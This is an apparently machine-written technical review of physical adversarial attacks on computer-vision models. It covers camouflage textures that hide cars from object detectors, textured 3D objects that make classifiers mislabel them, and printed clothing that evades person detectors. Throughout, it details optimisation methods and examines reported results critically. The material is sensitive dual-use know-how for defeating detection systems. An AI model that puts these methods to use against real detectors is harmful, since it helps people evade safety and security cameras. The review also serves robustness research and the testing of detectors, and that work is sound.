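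DTA imitates only the renderer and uses the real detector's gradient. Its network, which learns shading from the game engine, takes a picture of the car in one flat colour and produces four colour maps that describe the shading. It then combines these maps with the desired texture by addition, subtraction and multiplication to produce a new picture. Because the maps do not depend on the new texture, the result is close to Mx + b.

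To train and validate the network, Suryanto and colleagues rendered the same car in different flat colours at each of 75 places in CARLA. Flat colours avoid errors in texture placement, but the training images then include no patterned cars, and so no examples of a bright patch on one panel reflecting in the next. The network's pixel-by-pixel arithmetic couldn't reproduce that effect even with such examples. The cameras for the training images were also all 5 m from the car, at a pitch of 15 degrees.

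### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

3D Gaussian splatting removes the need for a mesh or a game engine. It reconstructs a scene from photographs as a large set of soft, coloured ellipsoids called Gaussians, each with a position, shape and opacity. In *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation*, Lou, Jia and colleagues (2025) present PGA, which they describe as the first physical attack based on Gaussian splatting. According to the paper's supplement, a reconstruction takes 200–300 images, which the attacker can extract from a video, and the whole attack ran on one consumer graphics card.

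To render a pixel, the program blends the Gaussians along the line of sight. If the nearest has colour c₁ and opacity 0.6, and the next has colour c₂ and opacity 0.5, the pixel is

0.6c₁ + 0.2c₂ + 0.2 × (the colour behind them)

This is again linear in the colours, but it causes a problem for an attack because the second Gaussian may lie inside the car door, where no paint can reach it, and still affect the pixel. From another angle, it may dominate the pixel's colour. Lou, Jia and colleagues therefore added terms to the reconstruction that pull the Gaussians onto the surface.

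Each Gaussian can also change colour with the viewing direction. In a reconstruction this helps to reproduce reflections, but in an attack it lets the optimiser give the same spot one colour from the left and another from the right, which ordinary paint cannot do. PGA changes only the part of the colour that is the same in every direction. (The printed update rule adds the gradient of the detector's confidence. It should subtract it, since the attack has to lower that confidence.)

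PGA also adds noise to the background that makes the car easier to detect, then improves the camouflage until it overcomes the noise. This is meant to remove patterns that work only against one background. Lou, Jia and colleagues measured the results as AP@0.5, the detector's average precision when a detection counts as correct if its box and the true box overlap by at least half of their combined area. Lower values mean a stronger attack. On Faster R-CNN, the detector used to compute the texture, the full method scored 3.6% and a version without the background noise scored at least 8.1%. However, the supplement limits the noise to 0.001, which is a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file if colours run from 0 to 1. Reducing the limit to a tenth of that made little difference, with scores of 3.0% and 2.5%. The alternating procedure may therefore contribute more than the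 noise.

PGA's reconstruction still includes the lighting from the day of filming. Its successor, *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), separates that lighting from the surface colour. Each Gaussian has an albedo, which is its colour without any lighting, as well as a surface direction, a roughness and a metallic value. The attack changes only the albedo and can render the car under different lighting.

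This separation failed on whole scenes because the photographs showed the outer areas from too few angles. R-PGA therefore reconstructs only the car and uses an image-translation model to generate a background with matching light. It trains that model on 21,600 pairs of images from the CARLA simulator, so the attack still depends on a simulator for its backgrounds. Optimising the texture took 20,000 steps of eight views each on a cluster with four graphics cards.

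R-PGA also selects difficult views more often. It keeps a running difficulty score s for each combination of angle, distance and light, and selects combinations with probability proportional to exp(s). A view with a score of 0.9 therefore comes up about twice as often as one with 0.2. Lou, Liang and colleagues prove that this sampling minimises an upper bound on the worst view's loss, assuming the scores equal the current losses. At their settings the bound is too loose to be useful, because with 100 combinations it can exceed the worst loss by 4.6, while a detector's confidence cannot exceed 1.

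The ablation, which removes one component at a time, is better evidence. The values are averages over six detectors in CARLA, where the score for the unpainted car was 61.3%.

| Version of R-PGA | AP@0.5 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 6.8% |
| Without selecting difficult views | 9.7% |
| Without generated backgrounds | 10.7% |
| Without separating colour from light | 12.6% |

### What the optimiser may change

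The attacker has to choose which numbers to optimise, and the most flexible choice is an independent colour for every point of the texture map. A map of 1,024 by 1,024 points has about 3.1 million colour values. The optimiser can tune each value to a specific place on the car, so whoever applies the texture has to align it closely with the surface. Neighbouring points on the car may also be far apart on the map where a seam separates two panels.

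Repeated tiles need far fewer values, about 12,000 for a tile of 64 by 64 points. The gradient for each value adds up the effects of all its copies. Suryanto and colleagues chose tiles for DTA because they are easy to apply and look similar from different angles. But a colour that helps the attack on the bonnet also appears on the doors, even if it weakens the attack there.

During optimisation, DTA shifts, scales and rotates a flat sheet of tiles to match most of the car's visible flat surface, and varies the pose slightly at random to allow for errors. The match is less accurate on curved parts. The group's next attack, *ACTIVE* (2023), instead projects the pattern from three directions, which Hull and colleagues note makes it suitable for complex shapes.

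A third option is to produce the texture with a generative model, which turns a latent code, a short list of numbers, into a picture. The attack then optimises the code instead of the individual colours, which adds one factor to the chain rule. Hull and colleagues describe a 2024 attack that uses a diffusion model to generate the texture map. The result should look more natural than colours optimised directly, but the attack can use only patterns the model can produce.

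The size of the painted area can matter more than any of these choices. The table compares PGA with RAUCA, a 2024 attack that models weather and lighting with a neural network. The figures are averages of the results that Lou, Jia and colleagues report for four detectors, four distances and two kinds of weather. The unpainted car scored 85.6%.

| Attack | Part of the car painted | Whole car painted |
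|---|---|---|
| RAUCA | 44.3% | 11.0% |
| PGA | 22.9% | 5.9% |

The older attack, which covered a whole car, did better than the newer one, which covered only part of a car, so comparing attacks means little unless they cover the same area.

### Penalties for noise and unprintable colours

Free colours tend to turn into fine noise, which is hard to print and disappears at a distance. Total variation is a penalty that adds up the differences between neighbouring texture points:

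TV = Σ √( (difference from the point to the right)² + (difference from the point below)² )

A row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while a row with 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1. Penalising total variation therefore favours larger patches but still allows strong contrast. *ACTIVE* uses a smoothness term of this kind and another term that matches the vehicle to its background.

The non-printability score penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. It scores each colour by multiplying its distances to all the colours on a list of printable ones. If the printable greys are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a grey of 0.5 scores zero and a grey of 1.0 scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. The product shrinks as the list grows. With 30 printable colours at a distance of 0.5 each, it is about one billionth, so the penalty has practically no effect unless the attacker rescales it. Using only the distance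 to the nearest printable colour would avoid this problem.

PGA calculates the score on the rendered image, where shading has changed the colours, so the score does not directly measure whether the ink colours are printable. PGA also groups the background's colours into a few main ones and penalises camouflage colours by their distance from the nearest one.

These penalties compete with the attack, and their weight can decide whether it succeeds. In the supplement, PGA reduced Faster R-CNN's AP@0.5 to 3.3%, 5.8% and 2.5% with weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, but with a weight of 1 the detector scored 88.0%, so the attack failed. The scores do not rise steadily with the weight, which suggests that separate runs can differ by a few points. The supplement also tested random changes in scale, brightness, contrast and noise (expectation over transformation), which lowered AP@0.5 by only 1.9 points,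 from 5.5% to 3.6%. PGA already optimised over many camera positions without them.

### Sparse and conflicting gradients

Liang and colleagues identify two problems that remain even with a good renderer and suitable penalties. The first is distance. Suppose a car door covers 400 by 400 texture points and takes up 200 by 200 pixels from 5 m away. If each pixel takes its colour from one texture point, at most 25% of the points receive a gradient. From 15 m away, the door takes up about 67 by 67 pixels, and fewer than 3% receive one. The attack then changes only scattered points, which produces noise.

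Nearest gradient calibration gives each point without a gradient the gradient of the nearest point that has one, if the distance between them is within a set limit. Neighbouring points then change together and form patches that survive at a distance. If the limit is too large, gradients spread to unrelated parts of the car and the attack gets weaker.

A real camera pixel collects light from a patch of the door. A renderer can imitate this by averaging all the texture points behind a pixel, which also spreads the gradient across those points. Liang and colleagues' ablation doesn't include this averaging, so it is unclear whether copying gradients is better than more realistic sampling.

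The second problem is that gradients from different views can conflict. Liang and colleagues sort the views by loss, hardest first, then remove from each gradient any component that points along or against the gradients before it, and average what remains. If the hardest view has the gradient (1, 0) and an easier one has (−0.6, 0.8), the procedure removes the −0.6, leaving (0, 0.8), and the average is (0.5, 0.4). The table shows how fast each view's loss falls when the attack steps against the average gradient.

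| Method | Average gradient | Hardest view | Easier view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After removing the conflict | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.02 |

In this example, the procedure mainly gives priority to the hardest view, although Liang and colleagues say that it resolves conflicts. If the easier view's gradient were (−0.9, 0.4), that view's loss would rise. Prioritizing the hardest view may still be a good strategy, because the order of priority changes as soon as another view becomes harder.

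The ablation measures AP@0.5 in CARLA for YOLOv3, the detector used to compute the texture, and for Faster R-CNN, a different detector. The unpainted car scored 90.2% with YOLOv3 and 95.7% with Faster R-CNN.

| Method | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 11.8% | 41.0% |
| Removing conflicts only | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Copying gradients only | 3.5% | 18.3% |
| Both | 2.2% | 14.6% |

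Copying gradients accounts for most of the improvement. It makes each step 18% slower, and removing conflicts adds another 4.6% to the step time. Even without either remedy, the attack was slightly better than RAUCA, the best earlier attack in the comparison, which scored 13.2% on YOLOv3.

Removing conflicts worked better when each step included more views. Liang and colleagues take this as support for the method, but more views per step would probably help a plain average too. In *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion* (2025), they also tried to solve the same problem by changing the weight of each gradient.

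### Signs of failure

An average over many views can hide the angles at which a texture fails. PGA averaged 6.7% on Faster R-CNN across five pitch angles, but scored 21.0% at 20 degrees, the lowest angle tested. The gradient-calibrated texture averaged 2.2% on YOLOv3, but scored 12.5% with the camera level with the car. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tyres, which stay unpainted and are easy to see from a low angle. A camera in another car would have roughly this view, while PGA's tests begin at an angle more typical of a camera on a pole or a drone.

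A tester should therefore report results for each angle separately and include some angles that fall between the training angles. For example, DTA's network was trained on images from cameras 45 degrees apart, so a test at 22.5 degrees would show whether the attack works between them. If detection fails only at the trained angles, the texture is overfitted to the training images.

Fine adversarial noise stops working as the camera moves away. Suppose a texture has alternating squares with brightness 0.9 and 0.1, and each square fills one pixel. At three times the distance, each pixel averages nine squares, so the brightnesses become about 0.54 and 0.46. The contrast drops from 0.8 to 0.09, and a detector that the pattern fooled at close range will probably recognise the car again. The same test needs the unpainted car as a control, because distance affects detection even without an attack.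 In Liang and colleagues' simulations, YOLOv3 scored 60.4% on the unpainted car at 5 m and 90.5% at 7.5 m.

Before printing the texture, a tester can check whether the attack depends on unprintable colours. The tester replaces every colour with the nearest one the printer can produce, renders the object again and repeats the test. If the attack becomes much weaker, it depended on the unprintable colours. Athalye and colleagues found that colour accuracy varied from one print to the next, so they included random errors in each colour channel during optimisation.

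Simulated lighting is harder to check in advance. The gradient-calibrated texture reduced YOLOv3's AP@0.5 to 1.9% in a simulated night scene. Lou, Liang and colleagues, three of whom had helped develop that texture, later put it on a toy car and photographed the car. YOLOv3 scored 23.5% in normal light, 63.5% in strong light and 81.5% in low light, compared with about 91% on the unpainted toy.

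## Testing a texture on models and renderers it was not computed on

A texture that fools one classifier in one renderer may depend on peculiarities of both. A tester can check this by replacing one of them and trying the same texture again. Pestana and colleagues replaced the classifier. They used a group of six classifiers to compute six textures for a 3D model of a tank, then tested the textures on 18 classifiers. Each texture was designed to make classifiers give the tank a different wrong label: banana, chameleon, gorilla, ostrich, strawberry or tree frog. The labels came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

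### One texture against six classifiers

The attack starts from an untextured model and repeats four steps:

1. Render the object from several camera positions.
2. Optionally, place the renderings in front of randomly chosen photographs.
3. Run every classifier on the images and calculate the loss.
4. Adjust the texture to lower the loss, and clip each colour value to the range from 0 to 1.

The loss is

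L = (1/n) · Σⱼ wⱼ · CE(Kⱼ(I), y′) + λ · V(I)

Here, I is the set of images, Kⱼ is one of the n classifiers, and y′ is the chosen wrong label. CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y′. Every weight wⱼ is 1. V is the total variation of the images, and λ sets how strongly the attack smooths the pattern.

Step 4 of the printed algorithm adds the gradient of L to the texture when it should subtract it. This would make the target label less likely and the pattern rougher. Since the textures did fool classifiers, the mistake is probably in the paper and not in the code.

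Pestana and colleagues chose targeted attacks so that they could optimize the texture towards the same label on all six classifiers. In an untargeted attack, one classifier's gradients might push the texture towards "lizard" and another's towards "umbrella", and the gradients would interfere. Computing one texture took about three seconds on a consumer graphics card, with five views and 100 iterations.

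### Why adversarially trained classifiers help

Two of the six classifiers, DenseNet121 and InceptionV3, were trained normally. The other four were ResNets trained adversarially, which means they learned to correctly label training images that an attack had altered within a small bound.

In a toy example, classifier A scores "ostrich" as s + 10p, where s is the strength of a visible feathery pattern and p is the strength of a pattern too faint for people to notice. Classifier B uses s + 10q, where q is the strength of a different faint pattern. An attack on A can raise p by 0.1, which adds 1 to A's score and nothing to B's. Adversarial training discourages reliance on p or q because the training attack can easily reverse such faint patterns. The resulting classifier depends mostly on s, so an attack on it has to raise s, which also raises the scores of A and B.

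This matches Pestana and colleagues' observation that textures computed with adversarially trained classifiers looked more like the target and transferred better. They illustrate this with two ostrich textures, one from the mixed group and one from six ordinary classifiers, but their tables do not compare the two groups, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

The optimised texture covers the tank in recognisable parts of an ostrich, which raises the question of whether an ordinary picture of the target object would be enough. Pestana and colleagues tested this by wrapping the tank in a banana photograph and rendering it in front of four backgrounds. Most of the top answers were still "tank", and "banana" appeared among the top five answers only once. The test was small, but it indicates that the optimisation added something the photograph lacked.

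### Results on 18 classifiers

Pestana and colleagues skipped step 2 for these textures, so the 21 backgrounds appeared only in the test, each behind eight views of the tank. The table shows how often the 18 classifiers labeled the image "tank", on average.

| Texture | Accuracy on "tank" |
|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% |
| Banana | 8.7% |
| Ostrich | 3.6% |
| Gorilla | 3.0% |
| Chameleon | 1.9% |
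| Tree frog | 1.2% |
| Strawberry | 0.1% |

Results varied widely between models. InceptionResNetV2 still recognised the banana-textured tank in 33.5% of images, while VGG16 never recognised any of the attacked tanks. But VGG16 had recognised the original tank in only 29.8% of images, so most of its errors would have happened without an attack.

### An error in the baseline

Pestana and colleagues then put backgrounds into the optimisation as well and reported that average accuracy fell from 13.03% to 1.91%. But the six textures computed without backgrounds average only 3.1%:

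(8.7 + 1.9 + 3.0 + 3.6 + 0.1 + 1.2) / 6 = 3.1

The baseline of 13.03% seems to include the original tank as a seventh texture:

(73.4 + 18.5) / 7 = 13.1

where 18.5 is the sum for the six attacked textures. The same calculation nearly reproduces the baseline for individual classifiers.

| Classifier | Original tank | Six textures, added up | Average of all seven | Printed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
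| VGG16 | 29.8 | 0 | 4.3 | 4.18 |
| VGG19 | 32.7 | 0 | 4.7 | 4.56 |
| DenseNet121 | 81.5 | 1.6 | 11.9 | 11.78 |
| Xception | 86.3 | 44.6 | 18.7 | 18.62 |
| NASNet | 91.1 | 68.9 | 22.9 | 21.94 |

Thirteen of the 18 agree to within 0.15 points, and NASNet is the worst match. VGG16 is the clearest case because it never output "tank" for any attacked texture, so an average over those textures alone would have to be zero.

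The breakdown by background also suggests that the results count the original texture along with the six attacked ones. Its most common value is 14.3%, or 8 out of 56. Seven textures seen from eight views make 56 images, so a classifier gets this value if it recognises the original tank from every view and the attacked tanks from none. Six textures would make 48 images, and no whole number out of 48 gives 14.3%.

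The figure of 1.91% can't include the original tank, which would add about 10.5 points. Training with backgrounds therefore seems to have lowered accuracy from 3.1% to 1.91%, a drop of 1.2 points instead of 11.1. Pestana and colleagues do not say that they included the original, so this is an inference from their numbers. In the corrected comparison, accuracy fell for nine classifiers, rose slightly for eight and stayed at zero for one.

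Matching the training background to the test background made little difference. Accuracy in front of deserts was 1.36% for textures trained on deserts and 1.41% for those trained on grassland. Accuracy in front of grassland was 2.50% for the desert-trained textures and 2.35% for the grassland-trained ones.

The error also affects Pestana and colleagues' conclusion that some backgrounds make deception easier, which they base on average accuracy varying from 7.7% to 23.9% between backgrounds. If those averages include the original tank, a low value may only mean that the classifiers couldn't recognise any tank against that background. The forest column is an extreme case, averaging 1.4% (the paper prints 14), so the classifiers recognised even the original tank in at most about 10% of the forest images.

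### What the tank test leaves open

The attack was meant to produce particular labels, but the drop in accuracy includes every wrong answer. With the strawberry texture, for example, accuracy was 0.1%, but the other 99.9% of answers were not necessarily "strawberry". Some of the example images have "ostrich" among the top answers, though the tables do not show how often the classifiers gave the target label.

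The tests also lack a control that measures how much a random bright pattern lowers accuracy on "tank". The banana photograph shows only that a picture of the target rarely produces the target label.

The ensemble includes DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and adversarially trained versions of ResNet50, and all three architectures are also among the 18 tested classifiers. Pestana and colleagues describe the 18 as models outside the ensemble, so the weights may differ. The other 15 classifiers average 3.2%, so the overlap doesn't explain the result.

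A more serious limitation is that the attack and the test used the same renderer. The rendered tank was always pasted into the centre of a photograph and cast no shadow on the ground, and nobody printed the textures.

### A renderer with unknown camera and light

When Xiao and colleagues moved their MeshAdv shapes to the photorealistic renderer Mitsuba, the untargeted success rate averaged about 60% but varied widely. On Inception-v3, it ranged from 32.1% for attacks originally aimed at "chair" to 83.3% for those aimed at "bicycle".

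They also considered an attacker who does not know the camera position or the lighting. The attacker has the original 3D model, one photorealistic picture of the scene, an outline of the object in that picture, and full access to the recognition model. The attack then works as follows:

1. Move the virtual camera until the rendered outline matches the outline in the picture.
2. Keep that camera position and adjust the lights until the object's colours match.
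3. Compute the attack with these estimates, varying them slightly at random.
4. Render the attacked object in Mitsuba and run the recognition model.

The estimates cannot be exact. Xiao and colleagues approximated the lighting with five directional lights and one ambient light, while light in the real scene bounced between objects and varied from place to place. The random variation in step 3 allows for such errors.

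In one scene, the attack made a classifier label an airliner as "hammerhead". In another, adding an adversarial bunny made a detector miss a nearby chair. Each result comes from a single scene, so they show that the method can work but not how often.

### Targeted attacks across renderers

*Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* uses a stricter measure, counting an attack as successful only if the model predicts a randomly chosen target label. An ordinary object would almost never receive that label by chance, so a random-pattern control is less necessary here than in the tank test.

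The TT3D attack reconstructs an object from a few photographs. The reconstruction stores a grid of features and uses a small neural network to turn the features at each point into a colour. TT3D changes the grid and the network instead of changing each colour separately, so one adjustment affects many points. This makes it harder for the attack to produce fine noise that works on only one classifier. TT3D also shifts the object's surface slightly.

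The TT3D paper computed attacks on ResNet-101 and tested them on ten other classifiers, using 100 objects and 100 random views of each. An attack that changed colours and surface points directly succeeded 99.9% of the time on ResNet-101 but averaged only 3.3% on the others. TT3D succeeded 89.0% of the time on ResNet-101 and averaged 65.4% on the others. Most of TT3D's success on the other classifiers came from the texture, since the average was still 61.1% when only the texture was changed. The comparison doesn't include a group of adversarially trained classifiers like Pestana's, so it can't show whether TT3D's approach or Pestana's transfers better.

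The developers then rendered the same objects in two other programs and also printed ten of the objects.

| How the images were made | Success on ResNet-101 | Average success on ten other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| TT3D's own renderer | 89.0% | 65.4% |
| MeshLab | 60.7% | 48.7% |
| Blender | 83.9% | 47.9% |
| Printed objects, filmed | 83.1% | 51.6% |

The paper claims no significant loss from changing the renderer, but success on the other classifiers fell by about a quarter. The separate losses from changing the model and the renderer also don't reliably predict the loss from changing both, so a tester has to measure the two changes together. In Blender, the attack kept 94% of its success on ResNet-101. If it had kept the same share on the other classifiers, its average success on them would have been about 62% instead of 47.9%. The same calculation for MeshLab gives about 45%, slightly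 below the measured 48.7%.

For the physical test, the developers placed each printed object in front of three backgrounds and moved a phone around it for about 20 seconds, which produced 200 frames per video. Attacks computed on ResNet-101 succeeded between 21.4% and 90.4% of the time, depending on the classifier. Each of these figures depends on only ten objects, because frames of the same object are not independent tests. The developers don't explain how they chose the objects, so the small advantage over Blender may mean little. On ten more objects, attacks computed on DenseNet-121 succeeded 82.4% of the time on that classifier and 38.1% on the others.

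The attack also carried over at least partly to other tasks. A detector that searches for objects named in text found the target label in 76.9% of images, and a captioning model mentioned it in 32.3% (97 of 300). Both tests used a plain white background. A detector prompted to find a stove in a picture with only one object might sometimes mark that object even without an attack, and the paper does not give the rate for unaltered objects. The captioning result is more convincing because the model had to produce the label itself.

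These figures also depend on how much the attack may change the object's appearance. When the developers cut the penalty for visible change to a tenth, success exceeded 80% on most classifiers. When they increased the penalty tenfold, the lowest success rate was just above 30%.

### Vehicle textures and random patterns

Tests on vehicles show that a texture can fail badly in a different renderer. In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto and colleagues moved four vehicle textures from the renderers used to compute them into Unreal Engine 4, keeping YOLOv3 as the detector. DAS and FCA are earlier attacks that used a simple mesh renderer, and DTA is the group's own previous attack. The unpainted car scored 99.6% AP@0.5 in Unreal Engine.

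| Attack | In its original renderer | In Unreal Engine |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88.6% | 96.1% |
| FCA | 52.1% | 92.3% |
| DTA | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| ACTIVE | 1.3% | 7.3% |

FCA almost stopped working. Suryanto and colleagues found that much of its pattern was hidden by reflections on the car's metallic paint, which the mesh renderer could not simulate. DTA and ACTIVE had an advantage because their neural renderers had been trained on Unreal Engine images. For them, the test measures how well the network imitates a known engine and does not show that either texture would work in an unfamiliar one.

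ACTIVE's better result seems to come mainly from how it places and varies the pattern. In a separate test on YOLOv3, the basic version averaged 59%. This fell to 46% with the texture projected from three directions, to 41% with random changes to the size and brightness of the images, and to 24% with both. ACTIVE also suppresses every label the detector might give the car, not just "car", but this improved the full version by only about two points.

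Suryanto and colleagues then tested different cars and scenes with six detectors, five of which the attack had not used. Unlike Pestana and colleagues, they included a random pattern and an ordinary camouflage pattern as controls.

| Detector | Unpainted car | Random pattern | Ordinary camouflage | ACTIVE | ACTIVE's gain over random, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (used by the attack) | 86.0% | 66.9% | 60.7% | 22.6% | 44 |
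| YOLOv7 | 92.5% | 85.7% | 69.6% | 41.6% | 44 |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 83.2% | 69.6% | 55.7% | 30.4% | 39 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 82.6% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 42.0% | 28 |
| Deformable DETR | 83.8% | 47.8% | 49.9% | 14.7% | 33 |
| PVT | 88.6% | 78.4% | 67.5% | 51.5% | 27 |

The adversarial part of the pattern does more damage on YOLOv7 than on Deformable DETR, a transformer, even though Deformable DETR has the lowest score under attack. A control pattern of random colours accounts for just over half of Deformable DETR's drop but hardly affects YOLOv7. On PVT, ordinary camouflage, another control, accounts for more than half of the drop.

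The texture also disrupted segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel. On one segmentation model, it cut the share of the car's pixels labelled "car" from 90.7% to 17.5%. A random pattern reduced the share to 78.2%, and ordinary camouflage reduced it to 50.2%. The optimisation did not use this model, so the attack transferred to another task.

Finally, the group printed two one-tenth-scale toy cars, one plain and one with the ACTIVE texture. YOLOv3's score fell from 90.8% on the plain car to 8.8% on the camouflaged one. Four detectors that the attack had not used scored between 26.3% and 48.8% on the camouflaged car. No printed car had a random pattern, so the test can't separate the effect of the attack from that of covering a car in bright shapes.

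### Choosing which models to attack together

Pestana and colleagues found their mixture of classifiers by trial and error. A more systematic method appeared in May 2026. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, choose surrogate models by comparing their gradients. (This is a different group from the one that developed CIASA.) For two models with gradients a and b, the similarity is

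S = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 if both models call for the same change and −1 if they call for opposite changes. The method starts with the least similar pair and then repeatedly adds the model whose closest match in the group is weakest. Suppose the group contains A and B. Candidate C has similarities of 0.1 and 0.6 to them, and candidate D has 0.3 and 0.4. The method chooses D, because its closest match is 0.4 and C's is 0.6.

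This procedure selected YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet, four detectors with quite different designs. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that two closely related detectors made a much weaker surrogate pair than two dissimilar ones. Performance improved when they increased the number of surrogates from two to four, but a fifth, RTMDet, added little because its gradients resembled those of detectors already in the group.

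Dissimilar models produce conflicting gradients. To combine them, the attack divides the texture into patches of 16 by 16 points. Within each patch, it adjusts the models' gradients so that they are at right angles to each other and equal in length, then adds them, giving more weight to models that still detect the car.

The adjustment turns the gradients (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example into about (0.95, 0.32) and (−0.32, 0.95). Their equal-weight average is (0.32, 0.63), compared with (0.20, 0.40) without the adjustment. Both averages point in the same direction, so here the method only makes the step longer. This can still help over a whole texture, because patches where the models disagree no longer change more slowly than the rest.

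The example also contradicts one of the paper's claims. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that the step becomes shorter when gradients conflict strongly, which should stabilise the attack. But the step length in their printed formula depends only on the sizes and weights of the gradients, not on the angles between them. The experiments support the method better. Working in patches instead of on the whole texture raised the attack's success rate from 62.9% to 76.8% on the surrogates and from 71.0% to 82.1% on other convolutional detectors.

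Here an attack succeeds if the detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%. The table shows the results in the CARLA simulator and on a 1:18 model car wrapped in printed film.

| Detectors | CARLA | Model car |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Other convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Other transformers | 80.0% | 70.6% |

Attacks succeeded more often on detectors outside the surrogate set than on the surrogates themselves. This may only mean that the selected surrogates are harder to fool, since the two groups contain different models. A fair measure of how much transfer lowers the success rate would compare attacks on the same detector with and without that detector among the surrogates.

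Besides lowering the detectors' confidence, the attack's loss has a term that flattens their internal responses to the car. This term strengthens the attack in general and has no special benefit for unfamiliar models, although Liu, Wang and colleagues credit it with improving transfer. Removing it weakened the attack by 13 points on other convolutional networks and 15 on transformers, but by 19 on the surrogates themselves.

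The paper's results on other tasks need the same care. An attack that used only detectors affected three segmentation models unevenly. The overlap between the predicted and true car areas fell from 83.8% to 71.4% on KNet, from 84.4% to 80.4% on SAN and from 85.1% to 54.7% on MaskFormer. Adding KNet to the surrogates lowered the three scores much further, to 37.9%, 63.2% and 27.1%. Because that attack already included segmentation, its results show transfer from one segmentation model to two others rather than to a new task. The depth-estimation test also added a depth model, DPT, to the surrogates, and the results table lists no other depth model.

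### Flat attacks that transfer better after rendering

Renderers can also improve attacks whose output is a flat image. Byun, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input*, start from the observation that people recognise a picture printed on a cushion or a mug. If an adversarial image really resembles the target label to a classifier, it should still do so on a curved surface.

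In each iteration, the attack places the current image on a randomly chosen package, pillow or book. It renders the object with a random camera angle, distance, light and background, then backpropagates through the renderer to find how each pixel of the flat image should change. No pixel may change by more than 16 levels out of 255. After 300 iterations, the attacker uses only the flat image, without the 3D objects.

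Byun and colleagues tested this with four surrogate classifiers and nine target models for each. The average targeted success rate was 47.0%, compared with 28.3% for the best earlier method on each surrogate. Replacing random resizing with the rendering in an otherwise identical attack raised the average from 20.3% to 37.6%.

Widening the range of camera angles improves transfer only up to a point. For attacks computed on Inception-v3 with the pillow, the average success rate over seven ordinary classifiers was 5.8% with camera angles of up to 5 degrees, 21.1% with up to 35 degrees and 19.7% with up to 45 degrees. Byun and colleagues suggest that very large distortions make the attack fit the surrogate's response to the distortion itself.

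The method works for much the same reason as Pestana's use of adversarially trained classifiers. A faint pattern that suits one model is unlikely to survive bending, shading and a change of angle, so the attack has to rely on larger features that also affect other models. But neither approach has solved the problem of attacking adversarially trained classifiers without access to them. Byun and colleagues' best success rates on two such models were 4.6% and 8.7%, while the same attack often exceeded 70% on ordinary ones. Pestana and colleagues list no adversarially trained classifier among the 18 they tested, so their low accuracy figures may not apply to a system that uses one.

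## Printed, worn and filmed attacks: what physical tests have measured

A rendered test leaves out the printer, the fabric and the real camera. Since 2018, researchers have measured how well attacks work when these are included, first on rigid objects, later on clothes, and most recently on printed textures filmed for video models.

### A turtle and a baseball

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with adversarial textures computed on the classifier Inception-v3. They randomly chose "rifle" as the target label for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball, then took 100 photographs of each object from many viewpoints.

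| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | 59 | 31 | 10 |

The classifier mislabelled 98 photographs of the altered turtle print and 90 of the altered baseball print. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so 3D printing alone did not cause the errors.

Athalye and colleagues averaged their 83.4% simulated rate over ten objects and gave no simulated rate for the two textures they printed, so the loss from printing and photographing them is unknown. Their hundred photographs of one turtle are different views of a single object, so they can't show how often a new object would fool the classifier. TT3D's later test used ten printed objects. The classifier Athalye and colleagues tested dates from 2015, and the same objects might do much better or worse against a current one.

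### When is a person hidden?

Unlike a rigid printed turtle, a shirt folds and stretches when the wearer moves. Most research on adversarial clothes aims to make a person detector miss the wearer, and the success rate depends heavily on what counts as a miss.

A detector draws boxes around the people it finds and gives each box a confidence score. Researchers usually count a person as hidden unless some box passes two thresholds, one for confidence and one for overlap with the true box, which is the shared area divided by the combined area. If the person fills a box of 50 by 150 pixels and the detector draws a box of 100 by 200 pixels around it, the overlap is 7,500 / 20,000, or 0.375. With an overlap threshold of 0.5, the attack counts as a success, even though an operator would see a box with a person in it.

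In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) showed that an attack's measured success can depend heavily on the overlap threshold. They tested AdvTexture, an earlier clothing attack, on the detector Faster R-CNN in simulation. It succeeded 99.98% of the time with a threshold of 0.5 and 21.7% of the time with a threshold of 0.1.

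### AdvCaT and the problem of folds

AdvCaT, an attack by Hu and colleagues, imitates ordinary camouflage. To lower the detector's confidence, it shifts control points that determine where each colour goes.

Stretching the texture at random during optimisation can prepare an attack for folds. But the texture map of a T-shirt consists of separate flat pieces, like a sewing pattern. The front and back may lie far apart on the map even though a seam joins them on the shirt, so stretching the map can push colours from the back onto a sleeve. Hu and colleagues therefore made a second map on which pieces that share a seam touch. They stretched that map and used it to look up colours in the original. They also bent the 3D model.

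In simulation, AdvCaT hid the person from Faster R-CNN, the detector used to design it, in 99.4% of images. Hu and colleagues then had the pattern printed and sewn into T-shirts and trousers and filmed three actors wearing them, with a success rate of 85.9%. The rate was 19.3% for clothes designed without simulated stretching and bending, and 0% for clothes with random camouflage.

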